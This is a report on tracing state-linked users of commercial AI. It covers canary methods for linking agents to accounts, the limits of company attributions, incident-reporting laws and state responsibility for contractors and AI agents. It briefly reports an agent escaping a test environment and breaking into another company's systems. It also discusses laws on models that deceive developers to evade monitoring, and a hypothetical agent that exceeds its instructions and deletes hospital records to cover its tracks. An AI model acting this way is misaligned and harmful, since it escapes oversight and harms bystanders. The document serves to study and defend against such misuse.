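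These individual cases don't measure how much of a person's style survives when a model does the writing. There is more research on identifying the model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that hide a statistical signal in a model's output, for example by making it slightly favour certain words. Rewording the text with another model can destroy that signal. Even if the signal survives, it shows at best which model wrote the text, and millions of people may use that model. To identify the user, an investigator needs the provider's records.

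### Tracing an agent to its account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the right record. They cite a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agent was responsible. OpenAI separately noticed that something had gone wrong in a test. The two companies identified the agent only when they combined their investigations.

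The proposed method uses "canaries", distinctive pieces of content that an investigator plants for the agent to read:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will find it. This could be in a reply to a scam message, on a web page or in a file on a server under attack.
2. The investigator records when the agent reads it.
3. The investigator asks AI providers to search their logs for the canary, but only around that time.
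4. Each provider ranks the sessions that match and checks the accounts behind them. It can then warn or ban a user, or give the investigator information if the law allows it.

The search stays inside the provider, so the investigator doesn't see other customers' conversations.

The simplest canary is an invented code such as "RMA-7T4Q19". If the agent reads a message containing the code and passes it to the model, the code appears in the provider's log. In tests on conversations and hacking exercises where nobody tried to hide, the researchers recovered every code they had planted. A careful operator can remove the code by rewording everything before it reaches the model.

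To identify careful operators, the researchers use canaries based on meaning instead of exact words, such as the tone of a message, its topic or the layout of a web page. An angry tone alone can't identify anyone because many messages are angry. The investigator therefore secretly chooses a few traits from a long list of ordinary ones and works them all into the content. The provider then looks for sessions that contain enough of the chosen traits.

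Suppose the investigator chooses five traits from a list of 30, which can be done in 142,506 ways, and the provider requires at least three of the five to declare a match. To avoid a match, the operator would have to remove three of the five without knowing which five they were. To be certain of avoiding one, the operator would have to remove 28 of the 30 traits from everything the agent read, and the agent needs much of that information to do its job.

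Chocron and colleagues chose five traits for each of three tests of the method: one with no evasion, one with general rewording, and one with an operator who knew the full list and rewrote any listed trait that appeared.

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
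| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rewording made little difference to web pages and hacking exercises. Targeted rewriting was very effective in conversations, where each trait appeared in fewer places.

Evasion also made the agents less useful. In a test with nine traits per conversation, targeted rewriting removed about a quarter of the names and numbers. In hacking exercises with six traits, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent. An operator could instead discard any content with suspiciously many listed traits, but the stricter settings tested also discarded 84 per cent of ordinary conversations and 46 per cent of ordinary web pages.

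Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If 100,000 conversations were active during the search, a 1.5 per cent error rate would produce 1,500. Choosing nine traits and requiring six would cut that to about 200, but the provider would then find only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The investigator could also plant a second canary with different traits and look for accounts that matched twice. If the errors were independent, about 22 of the 1,500 false matches would remain, but a person whose writing naturally contains many of the traits might well match both times.

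The tests may also overstate how well the method works. A model wrote the conversations, the researchers designed the 15 hacking exercises themselves, and they estimated the false-match rate for hacking from only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more material.

The method doesn't work if the operator runs an open-weight model privately, since no provider has a log. It also fails if the provider keeps no text or refuses to cooperate, and a provider in the sponsor's own country might refuse. The agent also has to read the canary, which is hard to arrange if nobody can predict where the agent will go next.

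A successful search of a provider's records identifies only an account. If the agent used a stolen key, that account would belong to the key's owner, and if it went through a reseller, to the reseller. A canary could link the victim's evidence to the provider's record, but that record would still have to contain something that identified the government.

### How far to trust a company's attribution

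Most public attributions in this field come from companies that sell AI. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* reports accusations that AI companies generate panic to show how powerful their models are, and quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified". The concern is reasonable, though one angry post is weak evidence for it. Attributing an attack to a government can make a company's model look powerful and its security failure more excusable. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of copying Claude.

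Anthropic's publications are easier to believe because they include details that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. Anthropic admits that Claude eventually helped a Chinese user with a report on suppressing dissent, and that the company's safeguards let through many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance software. These admissions don't prove that its attributions are correct, because it could report the failures of its safeguards honestly and still misidentify the users.

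The published cases can't show which governments use commercial AI most for covert work. Anthropic says it published its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Companies can report only the users they catch, and those users were often careless. Geography probably matters too, because people in China, Russia and Iran break Anthropic's rules just by logging in, which gives investigators a reason to look at them. An American or European agency could be an ordinary customer, and its contractor might attract no attention.

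Outsiders often can't check the evidence. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002, and in its biology cases it withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists. It privately shares more with governments and other companies, but readers have to trust that those recipients would object if the evidence were poor.

Hackers can also plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea imitated code from North Korea's Lazarus Group, but in 2020 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. An AI user could similarly write prompts in another country's language and mention one of its ministries. Users already lie to providers, as the Chinese torpedo specialist did by claiming to work for an American manufacturer.

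A convincing false trail in an account record would take more work than a few misleading lines of code. The forger would have to invent plausible colleagues, templates and deadlines, and guess which accounts the provider would investigate. Anthropic also checked the Iranian propagandists' roles against public sources, and treated the Russian drone developers' claims about government funding as unverified. The risk of being deceived is greatest when an attribution depends on a single clue, such as a language or a time zone. No published case shows a state framing another through a provider's records, though a successful attempt would look like an ordinary attribution.

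Independent evidence is the best protection against these problems, and several cases have some. OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. Both companies had seen suspicious behaviour, but neither identified a government client. Forbidden Stories described the matching brochure from S2T, the surveillance vendor, three years before Anthropic's investigation, so the investigation couldn't have influenced the journalists. Anthropic's investigators, however, may have interpreted the account in light of the brochure. The match helps identify the vendor but not its customers.

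The evidence of state involvement is stronger for Radio Lengo Songo. INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner, gave Anthropic the tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Its leaked documents link the operation to the SVR, a connection that outsiders can rarely document.

Microsoft's report on the hotel attacks is based on the victims' compromised networks and the malware, while Anthropic saw the operators building their tools. Both companies describe fake software updates, the sign-in code trick and malware that stops a computer from receiving new security updates. Microsoft found a program disguised as a "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic lists one called CloudSyncSvc.

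These details make it very likely that the two companies were watching the same hackers. They are less helpful for identifying the sponsor, because the companies' agreement doesn't count as two separate findings. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting. Microsoft cites the US and British governments for the link between Midnight Blizzard and the SVR.

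## What must AI companies detect, check and report?

The law requires AI companies to do very little about state-linked users. A company that finds a foreign intelligence service among its customers can usually close the account without telling anyone. As of December 2026, California and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, but these laws mainly cover deaths, large losses and models that escape control. Most of what the public knows about state-linked users comes from companies that voluntarily looked for them and published what they found.

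### What companies do by choice

Each provider decides who may use its models and for what. The large American providers forbid malicious hacking and covert influence campaigns. Anthropic also blocks access from certain countries, and since September 2025 it has refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are based in those countries. Without that rule, a Chinese firm could sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore.

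Some providers also check identities. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. A company can instead ask for documents only when an account looks suspicious. This spares most customers the check, but it helps only if the company notices the account.

Automated filters (classifiers) look for forbidden requests, and investigators follow up some of what the filters find. In each case Anthropic published in September 2026, the company stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies "where appropriate", which it decides for itself.

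A company also decides when to publish. Anthropic issued threat reports in March, August and November 2025, then none of this kind until September 2026. That report covers operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so readers may have waited nine months to learn about some of them. OpenAI reported the Chinese plan against the politician Sanae Takaichi about four months after a user asked for help with it.

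The companies' reports also differ in form. Anthropic numbers the groups it reports, Google uses its own names for hackers, and OpenAI sometimes devotes a whole report to one operation. Because companies may describe the same group under different names, nobody can add up the reports to count the state-linked users the industry has caught.

No company sees everything an operator does. OpenAI noted in February 2026 that operators seldom limit their activity to one platform, and that some use several AI models. For example, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities by someone who used both OpenAI's models and Claude.

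One proposal is to create a standard format for alerts about malicious AI agents, and an exchange where AI companies, cloud companies and governments would pool their evidence and coordinate their responses. The exchange would be modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share signs of online fraud. It could help detect the pools of accounts that Chinese hacking groups have built, because each provider sees only a fraction of the groups' requests. But joining would be voluntary unless governments required it, and the exchange would receive only what its members had noticed.

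### Three laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury.
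- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Customer misuse could fall under the second kind, but catastrophic risk is defined narrowly. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

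GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude attack about 30 organisations, would not meet this test, based on the published facts. Anthropic reported no damage on that scale, and people approved the important steps. The oversight condition has the odd effect of making an attack less likely to count the more closely a state's officers supervise it.

Influence campaigns and surveillance fit the definition even less well. CalMatters (2025) reports critics' complaints that SB 53 leaves out disinformation and doesn't apply to AI systems that governments use to profile people. The system that a consultant designed for Mali's intelligence service monitors 25 million SIM cards, and the law would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone about it.

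SB 53 also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A lawful operation by an American agency therefore wouldn't count, however much damage it did, while a foreign agency's operation might.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform a suitable authority if lives are in immediate danger. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the consequences of these reports are unclear. Even if a government's operation did enough damage to require a report, the public might not learn which government was responsible.

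New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that it has happened. The shorter deadline doesn't affect state-linked activity that falls outside those four kinds.

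The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

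One death is enough to trigger the duty to report, and the part about fundamental rights might cover a foreign government's use of a model to track a dissident living in Europe. Regulators might not read it that way, because the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a model that does what a spy asks has not malfunctioned. In any case, the duty depends on the harm, so a company doesn't have to report a customer just because the customer turns out to be an intelligence service.

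Sanctions law instead restricts who the customer can be. American companies may not serve people and organisations on the US sanctions lists, and the Treasury can fine a company even if it didn't know whom it was serving. This gives providers a reason to avoid such customers, but the restriction applies only to listed names, and a listed customer can use a front company to keep its name out of the transaction.

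### Bills and voluntary commitments in 2026

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in June 2026, comes closer to requiring reports on state-linked users. It would give developers seven days to report certain events concerning the model to the Secretary of Commerce. These include the model trying to evade human control, theft of its parameters, and the discovery that it could greatly speed up attacks on important software or infrastructure.

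The developer would also have to include "any known or suspected threat actor" in its report. If a company discovered a dangerous hacking ability because a state-linked group was using it, the group would appear in the report as a detail. GTG-1002 might well have qualified, but the propaganda for Radio Lengo Songo, the Central African station, would not have, because the bill doesn't list influence campaigns. The Secretary could add categories, however. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House committee on 25 June.

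Representative Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July. It keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of catastrophic risks, regardless of human oversight. A closely supervised state hacking operation could therefore fall within the definition if a model gave help that wasn't publicly available and the damage was large enough.

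It also drops the requirement that stolen parameters or loss of control cause death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report. The bill would also create a public register of large developers, who would have to disclose their ultimate owners, but the government would still not know who owns the developers' customers.

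Two other proposals would have a less direct effect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, the bill could remove the California and New York reporting duties. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports on an October bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign copying of their models. The networks of fake accounts used for copying resemble those of access resellers, so this advice, which would not be binding, might help companies find both.

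The White House has so far preferred agreements to rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Their commitments are voluntary and concern internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House said that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

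These measures check how a company behaves but don't check who its customers are. An auditor might ask how a company looks for state-linked users, but the company could meet all three commitments without identifying any. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering giving the accord legal force.

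### The customer checks that never took effect

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring customer checks by companies that rent out computers, but not by those that sell access to finished models. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), American cloud companies and foreign firms reselling their services would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners. The National Law Review compares this to the know-your-customer records that banks keep. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreigners who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

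This would have affected several of the cases that AI companies later published, because operators often rent servers to disguise their location. The service that gave military-linked scientists access to Claude relayed its traffic through American infrastructure, and some states may run open-weight models on rented machines. A cloud company that knew who was really renting a server could have helped investigators identify the customer behind a reseller or front company.

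The Commerce Department collected comments on its proposed user identification rule for cloud services until 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) shows no step after that date, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) lists the proposal as not finalised. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders on which the proposal was based.

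Business groups had opposed it, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which called customer checks costly, burdensome for small businesses and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. The Chamber represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but resellers have opened thousands of accounts with false identities, which suggests that cheap checks wouldn't achieve much.

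### Eighteen days of export control

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department tried a much blunter control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

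The Commerce Department's rule was about nationality, but the stated worry was narrower. Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, cites a Reuters report that officials feared use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. According to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, from Cyber Security News, the letter relied partly on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which deals with military-intelligence users.

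Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company probably could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

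The episode left open whether a provider exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, a question raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. Export rules were written for goods and technical information that leave the country, but the model stays on the provider's computers and only its answer crosses the border. If answering a prompt counts as an export, ordinary export law could already require some checks on users. If not, a general duty to check them would probably need new legislation.

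### Banks and exporters as models

A future law could copy the rules for banking or export control. American banks must file a suspicious-activity report with the Treasury when they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose. They normally have 30 days to file, they must not tell the customer, and the law protects them from lawsuits over the report. A similar rule for AI would require providers to report suspicious prompts or behaviour to a government office.

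Before a sale, exporters have to compare the buyer's name with government lists and look for warning signs, such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for. They need a licence if they know, or should realise, that certain restricted users will receive the product. A similar rule for AI would require providers to ask who a customer is, who owns it and who it is working for.

The two models would catch different users:

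| Route to the model | Reports on suspicious use | Checks before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| False name or location | Useful if the text gives the user away | Stop a careless lie; forged or borrowed documents may pass |
| Contractor or front firm | Useful if the contractor mentions the client | Force the contractor to name the client or lie |
| Access reseller | Identify the reseller's accounts, but seldom its customer | Make it harder to open accounts in bulk |
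| User's own pool of accounts | One office could match reports from several providers | Make every extra account more expensive |
| Platform with zero data retention | Little or no text to report | Useful if the platform must name its own customers |
| Stolen API key | Useful once the provider or owner notices | No help, because the real owner passed the check |
| AI company that forwards requests | Could reveal the real user through the text | May stop the fake accounts |
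| Open-weight model on the user's machine | No help | No help |

An end-user check is useful even when a contractor lies to pass it. The consultant in Bamako didn't have to tell Anthropic about Mali's intelligence service to subscribe. The check would have required the consultant to name the agency or make a false statement, and investigators could later use that statement as evidence of concealment.

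Reports would be more useful to a government trying to connect scattered evidence, but there would be a great many of them. American banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

### Why most of the people flagged would be innocent

State-linked users are rare, which limits what any detector can do. In an invented example, a provider has 20 million accounts, 200 of them run by state-linked operators. Its detector correctly flags 99 per cent of the state-linked accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 198 state-linked accounts and about 20,000 others.

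The detector catches 198 of the 200 operators. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the nearly 20 million innocent accounts, or about 20,000. Only about 1 per cent of its flags are therefore correct (198 ÷ 20,198). The other flagged accounts might belong to security testers, journalists writing about Taiwan, or academics translating police documents.

The next table shows the results if the provider improves the detector, or if it runs the same detector only on 3,100 accounts flagged by a tip or a suspicious network address. In this invented group, 100 accounts are state-linked.

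| Accounts examined | State-linked accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 million | 198 | 20,000 | 1% |
| All 20 million, with a tenth of the false alarms | 198 | 2,000 | 9% |
| 3,100 accounts with a prior lead | 99 | 3 | 97% |

Narrowing the search helps far more than improving the detector, although it misses the 100 operators outside the group. Many published cases began with a lead, such as Microsoft's information about five hacking groups in 2024 or the tip about the user in Bangui.

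The design of a reporting duty matters for the same reason. If the law required the provider to report every flag, the government would receive about 20,000 innocent people's names along with 198 useful ones. If it required a report only after an investigation, ten people would need about a year to investigate the flagged accounts, at an hour per account. A company facing fines for missed cases would be tempted to skip the investigation and report every flag.

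### Objections to a duty

A duty to search for spies would also reduce privacy. People tell AI models about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and companies would examine these conversations more closely and keep them for longer. Moran's bill would let the Secretary of Commerce share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It limits how the government can use a report against the developer that filed it, but does not similarly protect a customer whom the developer wrongly names as a suspected threat actor.

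Safeguards could reduce this problem. A law could require human review before a report is made, make companies delete unfounded reports, and let them search their own records without handing over other customers' conversations. The canary method proposed by Chocron and colleagues uses this kind of search. Providers already scan conversations under rules they write themselves, so a law could limit that scanning as well as expand it.

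Other governments could copy a reporting rule, so it would matter which government received the reports. An Iranian or Chinese office that received reports on "suspicious" prompts would be most interested in dissidents.

Law firms, hospitals and manufacturers have a related objection, since they pay for zero data retention to stop providers from keeping their clients' secrets. Identity checks suit these customers better than content checks, because a provider can find out who owns a company without storing its prompts. Filters can also stop a dangerous request as it arrives, as Anthropic's did with the military-linked grant application. But checking a platform's identity does little unless the platform must also name its own customers.

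The June order shows how easily such checks can turn into discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check users' nationality. A rule based on nationality would treat civilian scientists from hostile states the same way as military hackers.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is working for a state. The Americans who hacked for the United Arab Emirates through DarkMatter would have passed a nationality check. Asking applicants about their employers, owners and clients would work better, but innocent Chinese or Iranian applicants would probably still face more questions than others who gave the same answers.

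The last objection is that strict checks would push state users to run open-weight models on private machines, which worries Mittelsteadt and colleagues even more than attacks through cloud services. Well-funded intelligence services may do this anyway, but checks would speed up the move, and investigators would lose access to the prompts.

Other users, such as those who chose a commercial service for convenience, might rather answer a few questions than run their own machines. A provider could also let some suspicious accounts continue while it watched them. This would preserve the evidence, but the provider would be knowingly serving a state's hackers or secret police and would have to stop them before they harmed anyone.

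## When is a state legally responsible for a contractor or an AI agent?

A provider might work out which government is behind an account and warn the victim. To have a legal claim, the victim would still have to show that the operation counts in law as the other state's own act and that it broke an obligation that state owes under international law. The use of contractors makes it harder to show that the act was the state's. If the operation was only spying, it may also be hard to show that the state broke any rule.

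### The Articles on State Responsibility

This two-part test comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, in which the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out when a state is responsible for a wrongful act. The Articles aren't a treaty, and much of their authority comes from judges who rely on them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, regards the article on hired and controlled groups as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as an obligation.

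Four of the Articles matter most for deniable operations:

- **Article 4: state organs.** Whatever a ministry, army, police force or intelligence service does in its official capacity is the state's act. Provincial and local governments count too.
- **Article 5: public authority.** A private body counts if the state's law empowers it to do part of the government's work, such as providing security, and only while it is doing that work.
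- **Article 8: instructions, direction or control.** A state answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough.
- **Article 11: adoption.** A state becomes responsible for a private act if it acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own.

Article 11 seldom helps against a deniable operation, because the sponsor aims to acknowledge nothing. Chatham House, which published Hakmeh and colleagues' study of Russian proxies, discusses President Putin's 2017 remark about the "theoretical possibility" that patriotic hackers had interfered in US elections. The remark probably did not amount to adopting the hackers' conduct, though an unequivocal endorsement of them as part of a state effort might have.

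Owning a company doesn't make a state responsible for everything the company does. When Iran's state oil company seized property, a tribunal did not hold Iran responsible, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. The Commission makes an exception for a company that is merely a device for fraud or evasion. Hainan Xiandun, allegedly created by Chinese state security officers, looks like a good candidate for that exception. An established contractor such as i-Soon does not, so a victim would have to rely on Article 8.

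### Effective control and overall control

Judges have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice reached opposite results for two groups that the United States had used against Nicaragua's government.

In early 1984, people paid by a US government agency laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The president had authorised the mining, the agency gave the instructions, and US agents supervised the work. The International Court of Justice held that the mining was an act of the United States.

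The contras, a rebel force, were a harder case. The United States selected their leaders and largely financed, trained, armed and organised one of their main groups. It also supplied intelligence and helped plan operations and choose targets. The court still held that the contras were responsible for their own abuses of civilians. To hold the United States responsible, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the Americans had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place.

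The court still ruled that the United States had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua by arming and training the contras. A sponsor can therefore break the law by helping a proxy, even if the proxy's acts aren't legally the sponsor's.

The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a looser view in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against civilians. Some of the charges applied only if the war was international, so the judges had to decide whether Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb army. They found that it did, because they required only "overall control". Under that test, a state must do more than provide money and equipment, and must also help plan and supervise military operations, but it need not order each act.

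The tribunal argued that a state could otherwise use the lack of specific orders to avoid responsibility. But it applied the overall control test only to organised groups, whose members follow a chain of command. For a lone individual, it still required proof of specific instructions.

The ICJ rejected this reasoning in 2007. Bosnia had sued Serbia over the war, including the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when the Bosnian Serb army killed more than 7,000 men and boys. The court accepted that Serbia had supported that army but found no proof that Serbia had ordered the massacre or had effective control of it. According to a United Nations compilation of rulings on the Articles, the judges thought the overall control test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". They added that the Yugoslav tribunal tried individuals and had not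 needed to settle when a state is responsible. The court did find that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide.

A victim is therefore safer planning to prove effective control. Chatham House notes that overall control is generally enough under the law of armed conflict, which could matter for hacking groups that take part in Russia's war on Ukraine.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, extends the stricter test to hackers. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-affiliated research centre. In their view, a state has effective control of a cyber operation if it determines how the operation runs, which includes being able to start its parts and order them to stop. Even a leading role in funding the hackers, equipping them and selecting their targets would not be enough.

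Instructions are often easier to prove than control. If a ministry pays a firm to break into a particular bank, it has instructed the firm, even if nobody supervises the work. If it pays for whatever useful material the firm brings in, it probably hasn't. US prosecutors say i-Soon hacked some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and others on its own initiative, hoping to sell the results. Buying stolen data afterwards would not amount to adoption under Article 11 unless the agency acknowledged the theft as its own.

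Critics argue that these tests suit older proxies such as rebels, who needed a state to give them weapons, whereas hackers can get their tools cheaply without one. Commercial AI makes the tests fit even less well, because a contractor can subscribe to a model or buy access from a reseller, and needs only money and perhaps the name of a target from the sponsor. The less a sponsor supplies, the less evidence of control there will be. Chatham House expects any change to the rules to take years, because the states that benefit from the current rules would resist it.

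### Is an AI agent a tool or an actor?

Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is legally neither. On the simplest reading, the agent has no conduct of its own, so its acts count as those of whoever runs it. They are then attributable to a state only if that person was acting for the state.

Most lawyers who have discussed the issue seem to lean this way. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop that American and Dutch military academics held on 12 and 13 November 2025, just as Anthropic published its findings on GTG-1002. Participants concluded that AI makes cyber operations larger, more evasive and easier to mount, but not different in kind, so the existing rules still apply. Some were less sure, because AI agents change quickly and their effects are hard to predict.

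The best argument for treating an agent's independence as important comes from a neighbouring area of law. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, ask when a civilian hacker becomes a lawful target in war. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the hacker must cause the harm in "one causal step" or carry out an essential part of a specific joint operation. Saito and colleagues compare three hackers:

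- One has a model help write an attack program, then launches it personally.
- Another approves each step that an agent proposes.
- The third gives a group of agents a broad goal and walks away.

The guidance covers hackers who launch the attack or approve each step, but it doesn't comfortably cover a hacker who launches agents and leaves them to run, because the agents then make the decisions that cause the harm. Saito and colleagues distinguish such agents from a landmine, which also acts after its owner has left, because whoever lays a mine has already decided what it will do. They suggest asking how much of the system's behavior the person had decided at launch, and note that current AI rules don't require anyone to record this.

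A state could use the same argument if its officials told an agent to "collect material on energy policy" and the agent chose to break into a power company. The state might say that nobody directed the break-in.

That defence is weak because the law on targeting covers a different question, which is whether someone is taking part in the fighting now. Most of the workshop's participants thought that a civilian who plants a bomb and leaves is no longer taking part, but the bomber is clearly still responsible for the explosion. Also, if an agent's independence broke the legal link, a state could avoid responsibility by supervising its agents less.

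Governments long ago rejected a similar excuse, that an official had disobeyed orders. In 1898 Spain argued that states must be responsible for such officials because there was usually no practical way to prove what the orders were. Without this rule, it wrote, "one would end by authorizing abuse".

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Existing legal rules for people who exceed their authority depend on whether the person was an official. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for officials acting in their official capacity even when they disobey orders. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort a French citizen named Caire. When he didn't pay, they took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their position and the means that came with it.

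The state isn't responsible for an official's purely private acts. In 1987 a tribunal decided that an agent of Iran Air, which was then under government control, was acting privately in demanding extra money before letting a passenger with a confirmed ticket board. This exception will seldom apply to an AI agent, which has no personal affairs. It might apply to an officer who used their service's AI account to steal for personal gain.

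The rule for contractors is less strict. According to the Commission, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people is generally not responsible if they carry them out unlawfully. Judges should ask whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the contractor ignored a particular instruction.

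Suppose a security service wants emails from a neighbouring country's transport ministry. The agent finds that the ministry shares a login system with a hospital. It gets in through the hospital and deletes records to cover its tracks, and doctors lose access to patients' files. The result depends on who was running the agent:

| Who ran the agent | Is the damage to the hospital the state's act? |
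|---|---|
| An officer of the service | Yes, even if the officer had told the agent to touch only the ministry |
| A contractor ordered to get these emails | Arguable, since the agent used the hospital to do the job it had been given |
| A contractor ordered to get the emails, while officials watched the work and could stop it | Probably, because the officials had effective control |
| A contractor paid to find anything useful | Probably not |

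If the contractor's agent had instead stolen patients' bank details for the contractor to sell, that would clearly go beyond the job.

Some of these facts may be easier to prove with an agent than with a human hacker. People can give a hacker orders in person, but they have to write an agent's instructions down, and the provider or the contractor may keep a log of them. The log might show that the contractor told the agent to stay out of the hospital, but it won't show what the security service told the contractor unless the contractor pasted those orders into a prompt.

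Even when the damage counts as the state's act, the agent's mistake may affect whether the state broke the law. The Commission treats this as a separate question, and the answer depends on which obligation the state is accused of breaching. For example, a state accused of trying to coerce its neighbour could argue that it never meant to damage the hospital.

### Four published cases

None of the following cases contains enough public evidence to make a state legally responsible, but each lacks a different fact.

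| Case | Easiest way to show that it was a state's act | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, which attacked about 30 organisations | Article 4 if the operators were Chinese officials, Article 8 if not | Who employed the operators, or who ordered the break-ins |
| GTG-14010, who tracked Uyghurs in Syria | Article 4 if the user was a state security officer, Article 8 if not | The user's employer, or an order to do this work |
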